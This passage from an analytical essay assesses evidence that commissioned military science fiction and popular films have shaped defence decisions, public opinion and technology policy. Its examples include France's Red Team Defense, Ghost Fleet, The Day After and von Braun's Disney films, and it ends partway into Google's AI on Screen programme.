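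For each scenario, the writers began with an assumption that people had treated as unthinkable and worked out its consequences. Researchers briefed them on the science, and officers explained how the armed forces operate. These advisers also had to keep the story plausible because, as Roussié and colleagues point out, officers who don't believe a scenario will spend the whole discussion arguing about whether it could happen. Designers then made videos, drawings and 3D models of a few important details.

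In *P-Nation*, one of the first scenarios, climate refugees and people who refuse government microchips gather in floating shanty towns, form a nation without territory and raid the coasts for supplies. *An Ecosystem War* depicts genetically altered nature spreading deadly green zones across the battlefield. The ministry published eight scenarios, two for a trial "season zero" and two for each of the three seasons that followed. It kept others classified, so outsiders can judge only the published ones, which may not be the most useful.

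The last two scenarios came out on 29 June 2023 at an event in the Banque de France. Université PSL's *A Final Season for Red Team Defense* says more than 50 experts had helped over the three seasons. In *The Space Rush*, companies and governments fight over minerals from the Moon and the asteroids. In *Facing the Hydra*, brain implants give civilians instant military skills, and an army of these civilians overwhelms French troops. The Ministère des Armées called the release of these scenarios the end of an "exploratory phase". In November 2024 it unveiled a successor, RADAR, which also involves industry and civilians. RADAR's first scenario is about a bacterium that eats the world's plastic.

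### From a scenario to a decision

A scenario can change equipment or doctrine only if it reaches the offices that write requirements and budgets. The public record contains very little about this step.

Fayet and Férey found enthusiasm among the ministry's forecasters. One interviewee said the project had "opened the chakras" of the hierarchy, and others valued it as "itching powder" on neglected subjects such as the environment and cognitive warfare (attempts to manipulate how people think). But the scenarios had not reached the whole ministry. Some staff found the period from 2030 to 2060 too remote, because the writers did not describe the steps between the present and their imagined wars. Fayet and Férey thought the planning offices would need encouragement to adapt the scenarios to their own needs. They also called the Red Team a "marketing tool" for the ministry, citing an interview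 at the innovation agency itself.

The agency's claims are cautious. In its annual report, the Ministère des Armées' *Bilan d'activités 2024*, it says that forecasters used the scenarios as a basis for discussion and that the project spread a creative spirit among decision-makers. It does not name a weapon, budget or doctrine that changed. The agency does report figures when it can, and the previous page gives 39,559 views for an intranet portal about innovation.

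The most concrete link is to training. In a 2023 document on innovation, the Ministère des Armées said that planners of ORION 2026, a large military exercise, were drawing on the Red Team's way of working to put the participating forces under strain. The document does not say that they used any of the team's stories.

The Cour des comptes, France's state audit office, examined the ministry's forecasting from 2017 to 2024. According to Theatrum Belli's summary, *Fonction anticipation stratégique et prospective des Armées*, the Red Team cost €5.83 million and RADAR €2.61 million. The auditors thought both were useful for making people aware of the improbable, but their impact was hard to measure and some of the money should go to research instead.

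€5.83 million ÷ 8 published scenarios ≈ €730,000 each

This overstates the price, because the money also paid for the classified work. The sum is small compared with the €986 million that the agency invested in 2024 alone, so one better decision about a large project could repay it. It looks larger compared with the ministry's direct support for strategic research, which was only about €2 million that year.

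The auditors also listed developments that had surprised the ministry despite its forecasting, including small armed drones and reusable rockets. Science fiction writers had described both for decades, so a shortage of stories can't have been the main problem. The auditors thought much depended on whether leaders take account of what they are told.

### Myriade and the Zelensky deepfake

There is one claim that a Red Team idea changed a real programme. C4ISRNET's *French military turns to sci-fi to fight Russia hacking, spur innovation* reports that in November 2021 the writers came up with Myriade, a programme to help countries detect the manipulation of public opinion. The following March, social media and a hacked Ukrainian news site carried a deepfake, a video faked with AI, in which Volodymyr Zelensky seemed to tell Ukrainian soldiers to surrender. Emmanuel Chiva, then head of the innovation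 agency, said French military leaders sped up Myriade after watching it.

Chiva made the claim at an arms fair in June 2022, three months after the deepfake, so he is unlikely to have misremembered. But he had launched the Red Team and had reason to advertise a success. He declined to give details because Myriade was classified. C4ISRNET cites no independent evidence, such as a dated decision or a budget line. The agency's pages on the Red Team in its 2024 report and in the Ministère des Armées' *Bilan d’activités 2023* do not mention Myriade. Secrecy could explain this, although the name was already public.

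If Chiva's account is accurate, the deepfake changed the timetable, and the writers contributed by having an idea ready when leaders wanted one. That would be worth something, but France was already working on the problem. In July 2021, four months before the writers' proposal, the government set up Viginum, an agency that detects foreign manipulation of online debate, and in October the armed forces published a doctrine on online influence. Somebody would probably have proposed a programme like Myriade after the deepfake anyway. It is also unclear how much of Myriade the writers invented. Their brief was to imagine threats, so officers or engineers may have turned a threat into a programme.

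### *Ghost Fleet* and useful fiction

The American version began with a commercial novel. In *Ghost Fleet* (2015), by the warfare scholar P. W. Singer and the former defence reporter August Cole, China attacks the United States and occupies Hawaii. Singer and Cole interviewed fighter pilots, Chinese generals, investors and hackers, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Warfare expert Peter Singer talks about his new ‘smash-up’ book Ghost Fleet* (2015). A reviewer for a CIA journal noted that the novel has nearly 400 endnotes. Readers can use these to check whether a weapon or a computer weakness is real, but not whether a war would unfold as it does in the book, because the plot is invented.

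Singer and Cole call the method "useful fiction", or FICINT, short for "fictional intelligence", and in 2021 they founded a company to sell it. In an interview, *Ghost Fleet, Ten Years Later* (Singer and Cole 2025), they say they have worked with more than 60 partners, including every US military service and members of NATO. They helped US Special Operations Command explore its future. For the Australian Defence Force, the company wrote *An Eye for a Storm*, a set of scenes about military education in 2035. Before the company was founded, the Canadian military hired the novelist Karl Schroeder to write *Crisis in Zefra*, about peacekeepers in an imaginary African city-state.

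*Task Force Talon*, a novel that Singer and Cole wrote for the US Army, uses the story of a young officer at war to teach the doctrine in the army's Field Manual 3-0. The novel may be an excellent textbook, but because its ideas came from the doctrine, it is hardly evidence that fiction changed the doctrine.

### Readers are easier to find than results

There is plenty of evidence that soldiers read *Ghost Fleet*, but much less that it changed what anybody bought. Many of the claims in the table come from *Proven Impact*, a page where the authors' company, Useful Fiction, promotes its work. Others come from Blackmore's *Want to predict the wars of tomorrow?*, a magazine article for which Cole gave an interview.

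| Claim | Who reports it | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| The book joined the official reading lists of every US military service | Useful Fiction | Commanders recommended it |
| The authors briefed officials in the White House Situation Room and the Joint Chiefs' meeting room | Useful Fiction | Senior people gave them a hearing |
| Many officers read it in one sitting | Cole, to Blackmore | It held their attention |
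| A general told staff to "ghost fleet" their memos | *Foreign Policy*, cited by Blackmore | It changed how one office wrote |
| The Marine Corps held "Ghost Fleet" war games | Useful Fiction | Trainers used the name, and perhaps the ideas |
| Its insights went into a $3.6 billion navy programme for crewless ships | Useful Fiction | It affected procurement |
| Useful fiction helped win approval for billion-dollar investments | Singer and Cole | It changed procurement |

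The navy's programme for crewless ships is called "Ghost Fleet", so somebody involved probably knew the novel of the same name. But the novel's title refers to old warships that the navy brings out of storage. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, had also started work on a crewless submarine hunter in 2010, five years before the novel came out.

Singer and Cole say that the billion-dollar investments "wouldn't have been approved otherwise". This counterfactual claim matters, but they don't name the investments, possibly because of client confidentiality, so nobody can check it.

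Singer and Cole list "*Ghost Fleet* moments", events that they think bore out the book. One is the navy's decision to give up its railgun, an electromagnetic cannon, too early. That may show foresight, but it also suggests that the book's readers in the navy ignored a warning. Singer and Cole say much the same about supply chains and computer security, which they think are still dangerously weak ten years later.

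A better case for influence is the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress set up to recommend cybersecurity policy. Singer and Cole wrote the scenario that opens its 2020 report, and Mike Gallagher, one of its co-chairmen, says the scenario made the stakes clear "to every reader". Congress turned many of the recommendations into law. But the commission had already decided what to recommend, so the story at most helped to win support for the proposals, and both co-chairmen sat in Congress and could promote them themselves.

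### Why a story might succeed where a report fails

The simplest theory of why commissioned fiction might work is that people finish stories. Military staffs produce far more documents than anyone can use, and the French auditors found that some of the ministry's monitoring notes got no response. An officer who finishes a thriller has at least absorbed the facts in it.

Supporters also think soldiers will remember what happened to a character better than a list of findings. Shane Shorter, the senior enlisted leader at US Special Operations Command, says anyone who wants enlisted troops to absorb a message should start with a story. He knows his audience, but he offers no measurements to support this opinion about teaching.

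The third theory, that fiction gives people permission to discuss unwelcome futures, fits military life particularly well. Fayet and Férey note that officers depend on their superiors' ratings for promotion, so criticism can look like insolence. They cite US Army War College research in which the most highly rated senior officers were the least likely to try new ideas. If French troops lose a battle in a novelist's scenario, a captain can discuss why without criticizing a general's plan.

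Singer and Cole believe that *Ghost Fleet* did this for war with China. They say that when they started writing in 2012, the security establishment was preoccupied with counterterrorism and hoped to make China a partner. But the subject was hardly taboo, since the Obama administration had announced a strategic shift towards Asia in 2011.

*The French army's Red Team program* (Michaud, 2025) uses "dysperformative" for stories meant to provoke action that stops them from coming true. The aim is sensible, but success is hard to recognise. If no army of implanted civilians ever attacks France, the warning may have worked, or there may never have been any danger.

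### The critics and the sponsors

The political scientist Eric Sangar objects to what the public learns from the French stories. *Deciphering the militarizing effect of military practices of threat forecasting* (Sangar, 2025), a commentary for the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), discusses *Chronicle of a Cultural Death Foretold*, a scenario in which people withdraw into digital "safe spheres", each with its own version of reality. Civilian institutions are helpless, and the army restores national unity by dismantling the spheres. Sangar calls the underlying idea "exceptionalist militarism", in which armed forces justify having more power by claiming that only they can deal with an existential threat. It worries him more because the ministry aimed the scenarios at a mass audience and the first book became a bestseller.

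His reading of *Chronicle* is persuasive, but it applies less well to *Facing the Hydra*, in which the French army is overwhelmed. He also infers the effect on readers from the stories and their press coverage, without measuring whether readers became keener on military power. The sponsors can reply that they asked for stories about the army's problems, so the army was bound to be at the centre. This defence works well for the classified scenarios, which only officials read, but less well for the bestseller.

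Another worry is that a vivid scenario seems likelier than it is. Each detail makes a story more convincing, but it also makes the whole story less probable, because one more thing has to happen. *P-Nation* needs at least five developments: mass displacement by climate disasters, compulsory microchips, large numbers of people who refuse them, floating towns that survive, and a decision by those towns to fight. If we generously give each a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is

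0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 3%

Experts make this mistake too. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off relations the next year. Those asked about both a break and a Soviet invasion of Poland gave a probability about three times as high as those asked about a break alone, even though two events together can't be more likely than either one of them.

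Roussié and colleagues answer that the Red Team was meant to widen the range of futures that officers consider, not to estimate probabilities, while other parts of the ministry did conventional forecasting. This is reasonable as long as the scenarios stay in workshops. It is less convincing when somebody uses one to argue for funding, because a budget has to favour some dangers over others. The designers' videos make the problem worse, since they were meant to make officers accept the scenarios more readily.

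Clients limit what their authors can write, sometimes without intending to. The published French scenarios do not name France's existing adversaries, which may have made the stories less useful inside the ministry. Fayet and Férey say other countries do not take this precaution. Blackmore finds little ambiguity in the American stories, probably because a client with a fleet to deploy wants a clear point. An author hired to illustrate a field manual would also find it hard to conclude that the manual is wrong.

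The French sponsors insist that their writers were free. Roussié and colleagues say the writers had *carte blanche*, though the agency's 2024 report calls their freedom "almost total". Chiva said in Université PSL's *Red Team Defense announces Season 2 scenarios* that the project was "not a gimmick" and that he hoped the writers would imagine weapons and societies nobody at the agency would have thought of. Cole claims less for his own work. He told Blackmore he wouldn't suggest basing a national security strategy on a novel, but that fiction can help people understand what a strategy's success would look like.

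### What a proper test would look like

An armed force could find out fairly cheaply whether stories work better than reports. It would write up the same facts, threats and recommendations as both a story and a report, then randomly assign units to get the story, the report or neither. The report would have to be short and well written, or the test would only show that stories work better than bad reports.

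Researchers would ask the officers before and after reading how likely they thought the threat was, and test what they remembered several months later. Every group would also do a planning exercise about a related danger, and judges who didn't know what each group had read would mark the plans. If the story's readers remember more and plan better, the method works, but if they mainly become more certain that the scenario will happen, the critics are right about vividness. Researchers should also check what message readers took from the story, because Singer and Cole say that a Chinese officer read *Ghost Fleet* as an excuse for an American military build-up and an American professor read it as a celebration of technology.

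The test would need many units, because officers who serve together talk to each other and think alike. Statisticians allow for this with a simple correction, in which m is the number of people in each unit and ρ measures how similar they are:

effective sample = total people ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

With 20 units of 15 officers and a ρ of 0.1, the 300 officers count as only 300 ÷ 2.4 = 125 independent people. That is enough to detect a large difference between stories and reports but probably not a small one. Showing an effect on procurement would be harder and require the ministry to record which documents its planners used each time they wrote a requirement.

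None of the main assessments of these programmes describes such a test. Fayet and Férey relied on interviews, Theatrum Belli's summary of the audit gives costs and a judgement, and Useful Fiction offers testimonials, most of them about how engaging the work was. France could easily run one in the "brain games" its chief of defence staff already holds, sessions of less than three hours in which about twenty officers and some civilian experts play out an imaginary crisis. Half of the sessions could open with a story and half with a report.

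## What experiments show about audiences

Armed forces don't seem to have compared stories with reports in this way, but researchers have run similar experiments on civilians. The results are relevant to a popular theory of how science fiction affects technology, in which a film changes what the public wants and the public then pushes politicians to act. Researchers have tested the first half fairly often but know much less about the second.

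### The "killer robots" label

Critics accused the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots of scaring people with its name. The political scientists Charli Carpenter, who had interviewed the campaigners, and Kevin Young tested this claim in *Does Science Fiction Influence Political Fact?* (2018). They explain in Good Authority that they asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons, using the words "killer robots" for some people but not for others. They also gave everyone a list of hit films and series and asked which ones they had seen. Half answered this question first, which reminded them of the films before they answered the questions about weapons. The other half answered it afterwards.

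Neither the label nor the reminder significantly changed opposition to the weapons in the sample as a whole. Carpenter had tried the label in an earlier survey of 1,000 Americans, which she described on the blog Duck of Minerva, and it made almost no difference there either. A majority opposed the weapons whichever words she used, and nearly 40% were strongly opposed.

Each version of Carpenter's question went to 500 people. If opinion is split about evenly, the margin of error on the difference between two such groups is

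1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ 500 + 0.25 ÷ 500) ≈ 6 percentage points

The survey is therefore evidence against a large effect, but it could easily have missed one of three or four points. Changing a label also exposes people to very little science fiction. Most people have heard of the Terminator, so those who read "autonomous weapons" may have pictured it anyway. The two surveys are good evidence that the campaigners' language did not create the opposition, but they can't show what Americans would think if nobody had made the films.

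Young and Carpenter found that people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons. This is only a correlation, because the researchers did not decide who watched the films. People who already worry about armed machines may enjoy films about them, or an interest in technology may lead people both to watch science fiction and to think harder about weapons.

The evidence is stronger for one part of this finding, that heavy viewers were even more opposed when the film questions came first. Because the researchers randomized the question order, the reminder of the films probably did affect these viewers, though they were a small part of the sample. It may have brought to mind a worry they already had, so this result doesn't show that the films caused the worry.

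When the researchers asked people for their reasons, most gave moral or tactical objections and only a few mentioned science fiction. Young and Carpenter conclude that Americans fear the weapons more than the campaigners' language. That seems right, although people don't always know where they picked up a fear.

### Dystopias and political violence

Stories had a clearer effect when researchers showed them to people. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (Jones and Paris, 2018) describes three experiments with stories about oppressive future governments. In each one, some participants read a passage from a novel and watched scenes from the film version before answering questions, while a control group only answered the questions.

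In the first experiment, 272 adults recruited online were each given *The Hunger Games*, *Divergent* or no story. The second used about 400 students and added a group who watched violent scenes from the *Fast and Furious* car films. In the third, with about 300 students, the extra group read and watched real news about anti-government protests in Thailand. All participants then rated how justified various actions were against a government that people see as unjust, from 0 ("never justifiable") to 100 ("always justifiable").

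| Experiment and story | Compared with | Violent protest: without story, with story | Armed rebellion: without story, with story |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, *The Hunger Games* | No story | 12, 20 | 13, 22 |
| 1, *Divergent* | No story | 12, 18 | 13, 24 |
| 2, *The Hunger Games* | No story | 24, 31 | 22, 31 |
| 3, *The Hunger Games* | No story | 25, 30 | 24, 29 |
| 3, *The Hunger Games* | News from Thailand | 23, 30 | 23, 29 |

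The increases are similar each time, which makes a fluke unlikely. Violence on screen doesn't explain them, because the car films had no significant effect. But in the third experiment, the difference between the story group and the no-story group was not statistically significant. Jones and Paris also used one-sided tests, which make it easier to reach significance when a result goes in the expected direction.

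In Good Authority, the researchers describe the increases as about seven or eight percentage points. These are changes in the average position on a scale, so they don't mean that 8% more people supported violence. Even after *The Hunger Games*, the average participant placed armed rebellion well below the middle of the scale.

The stories did not make people more cynical. Trust in politicians averaged 39 out of 100 among people exposed to *The Hunger Games* and 37 among those who were not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Jones and Paris therefore reject the common belief that dystopias reduce political trust. Support for open debate rose slightly.

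The experiments don't show how long the change lasted, because participants answered the questions in the same session. They also don't show that anyone behaved differently, and Jones and Paris think a dystopian story is very unlikely to make people go out and break things. For technology policy, the main lesson may be that the audience took from the plot an idea of when rebellion is right, and that the gadgets in either story had little to do with it.

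### Ninety minutes with a robot

David Kirby's theory of diegetic prototypes predicts that a film can make a new machine seem normal and desirable. Appel, Krause and colleagues tested something close to this with a complete film in *Meaning Through Fiction*. Of their 56 students, 29 watched *Robot and Frank* (2012), in which an ageing jewel thief with mild dementia befriends his service robot. The other 27 watched *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2012), about journalists who interview a man who claims to have invented a time machine. The two groups found their films equally absorbing.

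The students then rated, on five-point scales, how clear an idea they had of robots that help elderly people and how willing they would be to use one. They repeated the ratings about 16 days later. Those who had seen the robot film scored 1.00 point higher for clarity at first and 0.97 points higher the second time, so the effect hardly faded.

The students who watched the film were not significantly more willing to use a robot. The difference was 0.16 points immediately after the film and 0.12 two weeks later. With so few students, the first figure has a margin of error of about half a point either way, so the film could have made them somewhat more willing or slightly less willing.

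Appel and colleagues nevertheless conclude from three linked findings that science fiction leads to greater acceptance of robots. The film gave students a clearer idea of the robots, students with a clearer idea felt that robots fitted their own lives better, and students who felt this were more willing to use one. Random assignment to films establishes only the first link. The other two are correlations, and students who already liked robots may have given higher ratings on all the later questions.

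Even the large effect on clarity is less impressive than it looks, because one question asked whether the students could name several chores a robot might do for an elderly person, and half of them had just watched a robot do such chores in an hour-and-a-half film. Those students learned from the film what the robot was for, which is part of Kirby's theory, but the experiment provides little evidence that the film made them want one.

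### Before and after *The Day After*

The nuclear war film *The Day After* gave researchers a rare chance to study a very large audience because they knew the broadcast date in advance. The Arms Control Association's *The Day After*, an article about the group's own role in the film, credits the film with making the public more aware of the danger and leading people to demand action from policymakers. Surveys from the time support the claim about awareness better than the claim about action.

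For *Before and after the day after* (1986), Crossen, Smith and colleagues telephoned random samples of Americans on the evening of 20 November 1983, before and after the broadcast of *The Day After*. Opinions on weapons and nuclear war stayed much the same. The one surprising change was a rise in support for Ronald Reagan, apparently because some viewers rallied round the president in response to the threat. The team also checked letters and calls to the White House, Congress and anti-nuclear groups, and found no sign of a new mass movement.

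Overpeck cites a George Washington University poll in which support for a nuclear freeze did not change. This is probably the same study as the telephone surveys, not separate evidence, because William Adams, one of the researchers behind those surveys, worked at that university. A separate poll reported in *Time* found that more people supported Reagan's nuclear policies after watching.

The film had less room to increase support for a freeze because most Americans already favoured one. In surveys cited in Powell's master's thesis, expectations of nuclear war had also peaked in 1982 and were falling by the time the film appeared.

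Besides opinions about policy, people's feelings and intentions could also change. For *Fallout From The Day After* (1989), Schofield and Pavelchak surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and questioned the same people again afterwards. In the second survey, people thought about nuclear war more, were gloomier about their chances of surviving one and felt less able to prevent it. Yet they were more likely to say they intended to take part in anti-nuclear activities, especially if they had watched the film.

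Many of these changes also appeared among people who had not seen the film. Schofield and Pavelchak suggest that the public argument about it had its own effect, which is plausible after weeks of news coverage. People who skipped the film are therefore a poor comparison group, because they had heard so much about it. The researchers also had no group that missed both the film and the publicity, so other events that month could explain some of the change.

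The two surveys are reasonably consistent, because Americans could feel worse about nuclear war without changing their minds about what the government should do. Reagan similarly found the film depressing and took it as a reason to keep a deterrent. Overpeck describes two families who appeared on a television news programme after the broadcast. The family that supported a freeze called the film a slap in the face to complacent people, and the family that opposed one called it propaganda.

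Adams later surveyed viewers of *Amerika*, a 1987 television series in which Soviet troops occupy the United States under a United Nations flag. Before it aired, 49% of his sample thought the United Nations was doing a good job. When he surveyed the same people afterwards, 50% did, according to the think tank EPPC (1987).

### One month after a climate story

Fiction may change an audience's views only temporarily, and the best test of this comes from fiction about climate change. Matthew Schneider-Mayerson, a literary scholar, first surveyed 161 readers about 19 works of climate fiction, and most said the books had made the problem feel more urgent. But readers who choose such books are likely to care about the subject already, and he wondered how long their concern would last.

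Schneider-Mayerson, Gustafson and colleagues ran an experiment with more than 2,000 Americans, according to Weber's *Does Climate Fiction (and Filmmaking) Work?* (2024). In *Environmental Literature as Persuasion* (2020), they report that one group read "The Tamarisk Hunter", Paolo Bacigalupi's story about a future American Southwest without enough water. A second group read Helen Simpson's "In-Flight Entertainment", a realistic story in which two passengers discuss global warming on a plane. The control group read a David Foster Wallace story unrelated to the environment.

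The researchers chose people who were concerned or cautious about climate change, leaving out the firmest deniers and the most alarmed. Both climate stories made readers more worried and more likely to expect disasters and poverty, according to Empirical Ecocriticism's *Article on the First Experimental Test*. In Literary Hub's *Does Climate Fiction Make a Difference?*, Schneider-Mayerson describes the effects as small to medium. The futuristic story did not clearly outperform the realistic one, so the science fiction setting may have added little.

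A month later the differences were no longer statistically significant. Some effect may have remained, but if so, it was too small to detect even in a large experiment. The researchers suspect that a novel would have a longer effect than a short story, and that people need to hear a message repeatedly for its effect to last. These are reasonable guesses, but the experiment did not test them.

The effects of television may last a little longer. *Climate Fiction, Real Impact* measured the effects of a climate change episode of the political drama *Madam Secretary*. Viewers' beliefs moved in the expected direction, then drifted back, though many of the changes were still detectable after seven to ten days. They may still have faded within a month.

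Appel's students still had a clear idea of care robots after 16 days, whereas the readers' worry about the climate had faded by the end of the month. The intervals and methods differ too much for a strict comparison, but people could plausibly remember what a machine does for longer than they stay worried about it.

### Science fiction and views of AI

Much of the evidence on AI is correlational. Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 1,936 American adults in March 2020 and 1,205 of them again that autumn. When asked what first came to mind about AI, 11% mentioned science fiction, most often *The Terminator*. These respondents were no more hostile to AI than others with similar backgrounds.

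Watching science fiction did not predict support for AI in the first survey. It also did not predict a change in support by the second, which is a better test because it accounts for each person's earlier opinion. The researchers measured support on a five-point scale and viewing in four steps, from less than a few times a month to nearly every day. Each step up in science fiction viewing went with a change in support of 0.02 points, indistinguishable from zero. Each step up in following technology news went with a rise of 0.10 points.

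Science fiction viewing went with warmer views of AI among people who followed a lot of technology news, but with cooler views among people who often talked about technology. Brewer and colleagues think that news and conversation help people interpret the films. These patterns are weak and could have other causes, but they are some evidence against the idea that films simply make people afraid. American science fiction fans also tend to be keener than other people on uploading human minds to computers, even though this often goes horribly wrong on screen.

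Several of the same researchers had run an experiment on AI in 2021. They showed people pictures of either friendly robots or menacing machines such as Skynet, the computer system in the *Terminator* films, together with a text that presented AI as progress or as a danger out of control. Support for AI was lowest among people who saw a menacing picture with the text about danger, and highest among those who saw a friendly picture with the text about progress. Because people were assigned at random, this is causal evidence, but it covers pictures combined with arguments, not whole films.

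The 2020 survey and the 2021 experiment both predate ChatGPT, which gave many people their first conversation with an AI system. In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 30 Hungarian students before ChatGPT's release and another 30 in 2024 and 2025. None were studying science or technology. Each student was asked to imagine a very bad future with AI and a very good one, and separately to say what was likely to happen.

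The students described bad futures vividly, and about a third used a film as shorthand, including one who answered, "Like the Matrix!" Their descriptions of good futures were brief and vague, mentioning better healthcare or safer countries. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference an "imagination gap" and argue that it comes from a shortage of hopeful stories. The students mostly didn't expect the films to come true, but they thought milder versions of the same problems might.

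This idea about framing is interesting, but 60 interviews cannot establish the cause. Disasters may be easier to describe than gradual improvements even for somebody who has never seen a film, and the researchers had no such person for comparison. Forty-five of the students said they did not like science fiction, but its images also reach people through jokes, memes and conversation.

### What a large effect looks like

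The best evidence that television fiction can change how people live comes from soap operas. In *Soap Operas and Fertility* (2012), the economists Eliana La Ferrara, Alberto Chong and Suzanne Duryea studied Brazil, where the network Globo broadcast serials every night to very large audiences. Most of the heroines had no children or only one, while Brazilian women at the time had many more.

Globo's signal reached different parts of the country in different years, so the economists could compare areas that already had it with areas that did not. In places with the signal, a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year was about 0.5 percentage points lower, a fall of roughly 5%. About 1.6 extra years of schooling would be associated with a similar fall.

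The network did not choose its areas at random, and richer places may have got the signal first. But the economists found that the drop in births began only after the signal arrived. Parents in areas with Globo were also more likely to name their babies after characters in that year's serials, which makes it harder to argue that some other feature of modern life explains the result.

This study measured births, which people cannot exaggerate to please a researcher, and found an effect across a whole population over years. None of the science fiction studies offers evidence nearly as strong. Unlike a single film, the serials also reached viewers night after night, and viewers could act on what they saw without waiting for a government. Decades of films about dangerous robots might have a similar cumulative effect, which an experiment with one story would miss.

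### From opinion to policy

No study seems to have followed a story from its effect on public opinion to a decision about a technology, but researchers have studied the general link between opinion and policy. In *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy* (1983), the political scientists Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro examined hundreds of shifts in American opinion between 1935 and 1979. When policy also changed, it moved in the same direction as opinion about two thirds of the time. The two matched most often when the shift in opinion was large and lasting and concerned an issue people cared about.

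The effects of fiction mostly fall short of those conditions. Suppose a film moved its viewers by 7 points, about as much as *The Hunger Games* did, and drew an audience as large as that of *The Day After*, about 100 million people in a country of 234 million. The average shift across the population would be

7 × 100 ÷ 234 ≈ 3 points

If the effect then faded as it did with the climate stories, most of it would be gone within a month. Congress did not pass a computer crime law until 16 months after *WarGames* premiered.

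Even overwhelming public support may not be enough to get a policy adopted. As many as eight in ten Americans favoured a nuclear freeze, and the House of Representatives passed a non-binding resolution for one in May 1983, but the Senate voted it down that October and the United States never adopted a freeze. Most Americans in Carpenter's survey opposed autonomous weapons, yet their government was still resisting a treaty against them in 2018. A shift of three points is therefore unlikely to decide the matter, except perhaps when a vote is very close.

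A film could still affect policy without changing what people want. *The Day After* put nuclear war on people's minds, and politicians find it harder to ignore an issue that voters are thinking about. Politicians may also act on what they expect the public to feel. Before the broadcast, Reagan's officials had already arranged for the secretary of state to appear on ABC, so their response can't have depended on the film's actual effect on opinion. To study this, researchers would need to ask officials what reaction they expect before a film comes out.

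## Films and stories commissioned to change the course of AI

Technology companies, foundations and campaigners now pay for stories about AI, some to make people more hopeful and others to make them more careful. Few test whether the stories work. Their confidence comes mostly from historical examples. The one that best supports their case is from the 1950s, when the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun promoted a space programme to tens of millions of Americans on Walt Disney's television show.

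### Von Braun and Disney

Wernher von Braun had designed the V-2 missile for Germany and was building missiles for the US Army, but he wanted to send people into space. According to *The Disney-Von Braun Collaboration and Its Influence on Space Exploration* (Wright, 1993), he believed he could turn the public's love of space fiction into interest in real space travel. He began with articles in *Collier's*, a magazine with a circulation of about 4 million. Walt Disney was using a weekly television series to promote his new theme park and had little material for the part called Tomorrowland. His producer Ward Kimball contacted von Braun, who eagerly agreed to help.

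ABC broadcast *Man in Space*, the first of three films, on 9 March 1955. According to *Walt in Space* (Korkis, 2019), it cost about $250,000, a very large sum for an hour of television. An animated puppy sneezes and slides backwards to demonstrate Newton's third law. Von Braun then tells viewers that with enough support, engineers could build and test a passenger rocket within ten years. Disney's artists show the rocket taking off from a Pacific atoll. Disney said he wanted the public to know that these plans were "not science fiction".

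The usual estimate of the audience for *Man in Space* is 42 million, about a quarter of the American population. Wright took it from a book by Willy Ley, who had advised on the film, as he had on *Woman in the Moon* a generation earlier. Even if Ley's figure was too high, very few engineers have ever had an audience of that size.

### Did the film launch a satellite?

On 29 July 1955 the White House announced that the United States would put a small satellite into orbit. Kimball later said that Dwight Eisenhower had telephoned Disney the morning after the broadcast to praise the film and ask for a copy to show the Pentagon. *Man in Space Debuts on Disneyland*, on the website of D23, Disney's official fan club, presents the request as fact and calls the film "evidently instrumental" in pushing the Pentagon towards space. Pepper's *Well, Ward, They’re Following Our Script!* uses the same two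 words. Both versions seem to come from Kimball, so neither independently confirms his story.

Wright, who was the historian of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, reports that neither the Pentagon's historians nor the Eisenhower Library could find any record of the president's interest. But in surviving letters from August 1955, Kimball told von Braun that the studio planned to "ballyhoo" the film as a contribution to the satellite announcement, and von Braun answered, "For God's sake don't put it that this show triggered the presidential announcement." As an Army employee, von Braun had reasons to be discreet, so his reply doesn't prove that the film had no effect. The letters do show that within a month of the announcement, the studio was planning to advertise the connection.

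NASA's *Seeking Government Support for a Satellite Program* documents the government's own path to the decision. In January 1955, scientists planning the International Geophysical Year, a worldwide research effort, set up a group to study whether a satellite was feasible. The group prepared its findings on 9 March, the day ABC showed *Man in Space*, and its parent committee voted for a satellite the next day. Science officials took the plan to the State Department on 22 March and then to the White House, and the National Security Council endorsed it on 26 May.

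Eisenhower's advisers argued that a satellite would produce scientific data and help establish "Freedom of Space", the principle that a country's satellites may pass over other countries, which would later be useful for spying. The Soviet Union had also announced a commission on space travel in April, and Nelson Rockefeller, a presidential assistant, called the competition "a race that we cannot afford to lose". The film may have reassured officials that the public would like the idea, but the advisers' reasons, none of which involved television, are enough to explain the decision.

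The film also did not win von Braun the job. He spoke for two hours to the committee choosing a rocket, but it preferred the Navy's Vanguard, which Time's *SPACE* describes as beautifully designed but totally untried. His fame may even have hurt him. By 1958 some scientists were dismissing one of his proposals as a "circus stunt".

Public opinion is the best place to look for an effect, but the evidence there is thin. *Would you go to the moon?* (Edwards-Levy, 2026) reports that only 15% of Americans told Gallup in 1949 that people would reach the Moon within 50 years, and that 38% did about five years later. Gallup took the second poll around when the film came out, perhaps before, so *Collier's* may have contributed more to the rise than Disney.

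People could also believe in space flight without wanting to pay for it. Launius (2003), in *Public opinion polls and perceptions of US human spaceflight*, found that throughout the 1960s most Americans did not think the Apollo Moon programme was worth its cost, except in one poll at the time of the July 1969 landing, when 53% did. He concludes that the government went to the Moon for Cold War reasons, without much public demand. Similarly, the students who watched *Robot and Frank* learned what a care robot was for but did not clearly become keener to use one.

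Korkis writes that the films' huge impact on opinion "cannot be denied", but he gives no polls. The films probably taught a large audience what space travel would involve, and they may have drawn some viewers into engineering. The only official whose interest is documented is Leonid Sedov, a Soviet, who wrote in September 1955 to ask for a copy. Moscow had announced plans for its own satellite the month before.

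### Google's short films

In April 2025 Google and the talent company Range Media Partners launched AI on Screen, a programme to commission short films over 18 months. Google's *A short film program to explore AI on screen* opens with a childhood memory of the communicators in *Star Trek*, moves on to the mobile phone, and then claims that films have "similarly shaped" the development of AI. The phone is weak evidence for that claim because Martin Cooper's account of what inspired him has shifted.

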